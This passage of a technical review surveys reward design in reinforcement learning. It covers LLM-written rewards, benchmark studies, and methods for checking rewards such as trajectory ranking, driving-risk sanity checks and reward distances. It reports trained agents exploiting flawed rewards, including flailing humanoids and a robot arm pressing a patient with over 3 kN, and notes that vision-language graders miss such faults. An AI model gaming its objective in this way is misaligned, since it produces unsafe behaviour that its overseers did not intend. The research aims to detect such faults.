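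It is hard to say which addition mattered most. A configuration tested shortly before the final one led RDA by only 1 point. The final version judged agents at their best stage of training, no longer stopped training early, and trained 40 agents instead of the 24 to 30 in most earlier tests. Some of the increase to a 21-point lead may therefore come from the larger training budget.

### High scores for strange behaviour

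All these comparisons depend on the assumption that a higher benchmark score means better behaviour. To test this, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

| Suite | Correlation between human completion ratings and benchmark score |
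|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The humanoids flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl. To test whether reinforcement learning was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The fault is therefore in the human-written reference reward, and a better search for rewards that raise this score won't fix it.

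The Assistax example is more worrying because the behaviour could hurt someone. A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences, which the search had not used.

The study had only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). However, the HumanoidBench result doesn't depend on fine judgements, because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in all 73. The problem was less common elsewhere. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings across the study, 11 had low naturalness ratings.

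### Judging behaviour from images

RDA tries to detect this kind of behaviour during the search. A vision-language model first divides the instruction into subtasks, and each candidate reward has a component for every subtask. After the agent trains, the model uses images of it to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score in each round and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

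In one test, Lee and colleagues told a humanoid to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. An early version of the agent always delivered the package but leaned its torso on it, and scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. RDA detected that the hands were barely touching the package. It rewrote the subtask to require both hands, and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less. An agent with one hand off the package then received no reward for moving it. Adjusting the weights in a sum of rewards could not have ensured this. After further revisions the score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, whose agent threw the package.

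Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, using GPT-5 to write and revise the rewards. For the "alignment" score, GPT-4.1 rated how well the agent followed the instruction, based on videos.

| Reward | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
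| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
| Expert-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Most of the gain came from looking at the agent's behaviour. On two of the tasks, adding this step to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Dividing each task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment.

These alignment scores probably overstate RDA's performance, because one vision-language model chose the rewards and a similar one graded the results, so both could miss the same faults. The BIRD study found that Claude Opus 5's ratings differed most from the benchmark on high-scoring policies, by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of that difference, but in other cases the model rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome,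 and nobody noticed until a person looked at them. Contact force is even harder to judge from pictures, so a system like RDA could easily miss a robot pressing too hard.

### Preferences about the order of subtasks

Some instructions are hard to turn into a reward because they depend on what the agent did before. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, study agents that choose a subtask, such as "pick up an apple", and then choose the individual movements. They give each level its own reward:

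- The high-level reward depends on the previous subtask, the current state and the next subtask.
- The low-level reward depends on the state, the current subtask and the movement.

Qian and colleagues prove that an ordinary "flat" reward, which depends only on the state and the movement, can't express some preferences about order. Suppose an agent can reach the same state after subtask A or subtask B, and the designer wants C to follow A and D to follow B. A flat reward is the same in both cases, but the high-level reward can differ because it also depends on the previous subtask. Similarly, the low-level reward can make an agent avoid a stool only during subtasks that involve eggs.

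As with the coffee errand, a flat reward could express the preference if the state recorded the previous subtask.

In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates of each kind for three simulated tasks. In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other. In iTHOR, a simulated household, it had to alternate between apples and eggs. In Kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a particular order. The first two tasks also had rules about how to move, such as avoiding dangerous areas.

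| Task | Flat rewards: followed all preferences | Hierarchical rewards: followed all preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Kitchen is the most informative case because its state contains enough information for a flat reward. Every agent trained with an expert-written flat reward followed the chopping order. Only one of GPT-4o's flat candidates achieved this, because GPT-4o had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. With a hierarchical reward, it could refer to the subtask "chop onion". The hierarchical form therefore makes some rewards easier to write even when it isn't necessary.

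Thirty people who watched videos from two of the tasks largely agreed with these results. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave hierarchical agents an average of 4.76 and flat agents 2.42 for delivering one type of supply at a time. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

The percentages in the table leave out every candidate whose agent failed the basic task. The Rescue World figure fits 9 successes out of 13, which means it leaves out 11 of the 24 hierarchical candidates. Some of those 11 failed a check that the code compiled and used only permitted variables, and the others passed it but produced agents that couldn't do the basic task.

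### What a check before training can predict

As with the DoorKey constraints, whether a reward program runs or meets stated rules predicts little about how well an agent will learn from it. Checks that most programs pass can't help us choose between those programs. All eight button-press rewards passed, including the one whose agent never succeeded.

Stricter rules may not help much either. During the search that led to ERA-U, the BIRD researchers required each reward to give more to a recorded expert than to an agent acting at random. This requirement rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers eventually removed it. An expert and a random agent behave so differently that almost any sensible reward will score the expert higher. A learner needs a reward that also distinguishes between slightly better and slightly worse attempts.

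Even a short training run can be a misleading test of a generated reward. *RHyVE* (2026) argues that how good the reward appears depends on how skilled the agent already is. A reward that gives a beginner useful hints may later pull a skilled agent away from the task.

Another approach is to check the trained agent's behaviour against the rules instead of checking the code. In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, Tandon, Mishra and colleagues let users state requirements, such as how far a cart may move while it balances a pole. Their system trains an agent on each of ten rewards per round, keeps the rewards whose agents meet the requirements at least 70% of the time, and ranks those by the users' priorities. In tests on pole balancing and database tuning, agents met the requirements more often than with Eureka's rewards. This check takes the learner into account, but it needs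 a full training run for every candidate and covers only the requirements users state. The itch-scratching robot would fail it only if those included a limit on force.

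## How can a reward function be checked?

Designers can check much about a reward function without training an agent, including whether it ranks outcomes the way people do. But they nearly always need a training run to find out whether a learner will reach the intended behaviour. Most designers go straight to training. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

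### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst task. All had experience with reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students. As before, the task score was the number of steps without hunger, this time out of 200. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings.

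The researchers checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy from a model of the environment. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct. Only 14 were still correct when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to specify a very simple task.

The main cause was that people judged each state separately. About 83% ranked the four states by how good they seemed and chose rewards to match. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best state has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest, yet the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

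Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the 4 by 4 grid. An agent at the food gets thirsty after about ten steps, so it earns about 10 there. It then loses 9 walking to the water and earns at most 2.7 walking back. Its total is at most about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, whereas an agent that never leaves the water gets 0.3 on most steps. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate in this way.

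### Rewards tuned to one learner

Trial and error also fits a reward to the learner the designer tests it with. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by task score. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05.

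These figures probably overstate the problem for correct rewards, because the researchers had removed only the most obviously wrong rewards, and a new discount factor can change which policy is optimal. A smaller test used 107 rewards written by the experts that were correct in easy layouts. Across four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

In one case, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm avoided hunger on about 232,000 of a million training steps. Agents trained on the same reward with another algorithm, A2C, did so on 107. The gap was smaller in 30 further runs, but DDQN still averaged about 139,000 steps and A2C about 15,000.

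Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test of overfitting, because the discarded reward had to beat the final one by only 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, and the comparison did not use the experts' own algorithm and settings.

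### Ranking trajectories

People find it hard to put a number on a state but often easy to say which of two attempts went better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to score a reward function. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

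P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

For example, suppose a person ranks four DoorKey trajectories from best to worst, in the order of the rows below. The columns give each trajectory's undiscounted return under three reward functions.

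| Trajectory | Example values | Penalty for dropping the key cut to 0.1 | Goal reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Unlocks the door, then stops | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Picks up the key, then stops | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Picks up and drops the key 20 times | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score σ** | **1** | **0** | **0.71** |

Four trajectories make six pairs. With the smaller penalty, the last trajectory moves to the top, which reverses three pairs and leaves three in order, so the score is 0. The goal reward orders three pairs correctly and ties the other three, so it scores 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. It is correct but scores below 1 because it doesn't distinguish between unfinished attempts.

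The score depends on which trajectories the person sees. Without the last row, the reward with the smaller penalty would score 1. The score also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. If a reward puts the worst of 12 trajectories first and ranks the rest correctly, 55 of the 66 pairs are still in the right order and the score is 0.67, but an agent might learn that worst behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories, and took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards.

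In a test of the alignment score, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for the hunger and thirst task. A reward counted as better if agents trained on it did better on the task score. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the alignment scores. They also found the choice less demanding with the alignment scores (1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale). However, the "expert" ranking came from the task score, so it had none of the errors that a person would make.

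*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, without training any agents. The researchers then trained agents on the finished rewards. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the alignment score and 20% of the time if not.

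The size of this difference is very uncertain because each group had only five or six people. The average and standard error for the group without the score are consistent with one person whose reward always worked and four whose rewards never did. The score also saved little work, since designers who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

### When a crash earns more than staying parked

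A few well-chosen trajectories can expose a serious fault. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks and apply them to published rewards for self-driving cars. Four of the checks look for definite faults:

- shaping rewards that may change the best policy;
- a preference that people would reject;
- too much tolerance of risk;
- a loophole that trained agents exploit.

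The other four look for warning signs, such as an outcome that the reward leaves out or counts twice.

Knox and colleagues checked how reward functions ranked two outcomes: a car that crashes halfway through its trip and one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return, because the reward the car had collected for progress outweighed the penalty for crashing.

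The two remaining rewards failed the check on risk. This check finds the success probability p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Then p is 5/6, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the car completes more than five trips per crash. If a trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, this threshold is one crash every 55 km. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to set the return for a crash at about −100,000.

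Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States are roughly estimated to. Real-world standards don't apply to one of the nine, which was for a racing game, but they do apply to the other eight.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to drive. Similarly, a large penalty for closing doors can keep a DoorKey agent away from doors. The penalty that lets a reward function pass the check on risk can therefore also make it harder to learn from. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves.

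### Distances between reward functions

If a trusted reward already exists, as in a benchmark, a designer can measure how far a new one is from it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, the distance that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses for generated rewards. Two rewards count as equivalent if, for some positive scale λ and potential Φ,

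R_B(s, a, s′) = λ R_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The calculation has two steps. The first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of s′, the reward for reaching s′ rises, but the average reward for leaving it falls, and the two changes cancel. The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

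A small distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward, for a reason that takes only a few lines. Suppose that, after the adjustments for shaping and scale, no relevant policy's return differs by more than ε between rewards A and B. Let π_A and π_B be the optimal policies. Then

J_A(π_B) ≥ J_B(π_B) − ε ≥ J_B(π_A) − ε ≥ J_A(π_A) − 2ε

The middle step holds because π_B is optimal under B. Optimising B therefore costs at most 2ε under A. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound of this kind in terms of the EPIC distance D:

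loss ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the reward. K is larger when the chosen transitions rarely include those that the optimal policies make. The bound shrinks to zero as D does, but it is loose at ordinary distances. If every reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. A D of 0.2, typical of the generated rewards on Meta-World, gives a bound of 320, which exceeds the largest possible loss, 200.

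The choice of transitions also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one except near a distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly, so anyone who checked it only on expert behaviour would have missed the problem.

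The distance between two reward functions can't predict how fast agents will learn from them, because changes in scale and shaping can affect learning speed without affecting the distance. On the 60-state chain, the goal reward and the step penalty differ only in scale and shaping, so the distance between them is zero, but agents learned much faster with the penalty.

Later distances take the environment into account. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that EPIC may need reward values for transitions that can't happen. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. If that range is tiny, a small loss in return may be most of the difference between the best and worst policies.

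STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest expected returns a policy can get. In small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are much rougher in continuous environments. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90, although the true distance was zero.

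### Learning a reward from imagined trajectories

Ranking normally requires real trajectories, which can be costly or dangerous to collect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, replace them with imagined ones. Their method, EARS, has two stages:

1. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models write code for each feature and guess the range of its total over an episode.
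2. EARS draws random totals from those ranges and treats each set as a trajectory. It asks a person or a language model to choose between two such trajectories that differ in at most two features, picking the pair about which it is most uncertain. It then fits a weight to each feature.

EARS is guaranteed to use no environment samples while it designs the reward. This guarantee does not limit how far the reward can be from what the stakeholder wants, and some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible.

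Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three of the tasks that Pan and colleagues had used (pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control), with two target rewards for each task. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure alignment on 500 real trajectories. In the most realistic test, a language model made the choices after reading a plausible description of the stakeholder's aims.

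For the insulin reward that put health risks first, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. Direct writing did no better with a far more detailed description, scoring 0.21. On other rewards, the gains from EARS were often small, and it did worse than direct writing on one of the traffic rewards.

EARS also did well when the choices came from the target reward itself, but that test was easier than it looks. The target reward can't score imagined trajectories, so the researchers fitted a substitute to its ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation. They didn't train agents on the finished rewards. They say their aim is aligned rewards "rather than reward functions that can train policies".

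### Why effectiveness needs a training run

Each check needs different information and tests a different property.

| Check | What the designer needs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the reward values | The constraints | Constraint satisfaction |
| Value iteration | A model of the environment and a task score | Correctness in the layouts solved |
| Trajectory ranking | Trajectories and a person's preferences | Agreement on those trajectories, as evidence of correctness |
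| Indifference point | Returns for a few outcomes and an acceptable risk | Correctness of one trade-off |
| Distance | A trusted reward and suitable transitions | Correctness, up to a bound on the loss |
| Training | A learner, an environment and a budget | Effectiveness for that combination |

The checks above the last row do not take the learning algorithm into account, so they give the same result for a reward with every algorithm. But in the study by Booth and colleagues, the reward that worked with DDQN almost completely failed with A2C. Any yes-or-no check of its effectiveness that ignored the algorithm would have been wrong for one of them.

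For simple learners, theory can help show whether a reward function will make an agent learn well. Koenig and Simmons, for example, derived limits on how long Q-learning takes to reach a goal. There is no comparable formula for PPO on a large DoorKey grid, because the result also depends on how the network generalises and what the agent happens to explore.

Checking a reward function by training agents takes a lot of computation. In the study by Booth and colleagues, training one neural-network agent on a 6 by 6 grid took 3 to 11 minutes. At that rate, training ten agents for each combination of 107 rewards and three such algorithms would take between 160 and 590 hours. The faster checks save much of this time by removing faulty rewards before training.

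The designer also can't tell from a failed run whether the reward or the learner caused the failure, but comparing the returns of the learned and intended behaviour helps. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one that states the task and one that is tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then retune the second whenever the learner changes and keep judging every agent by the first.
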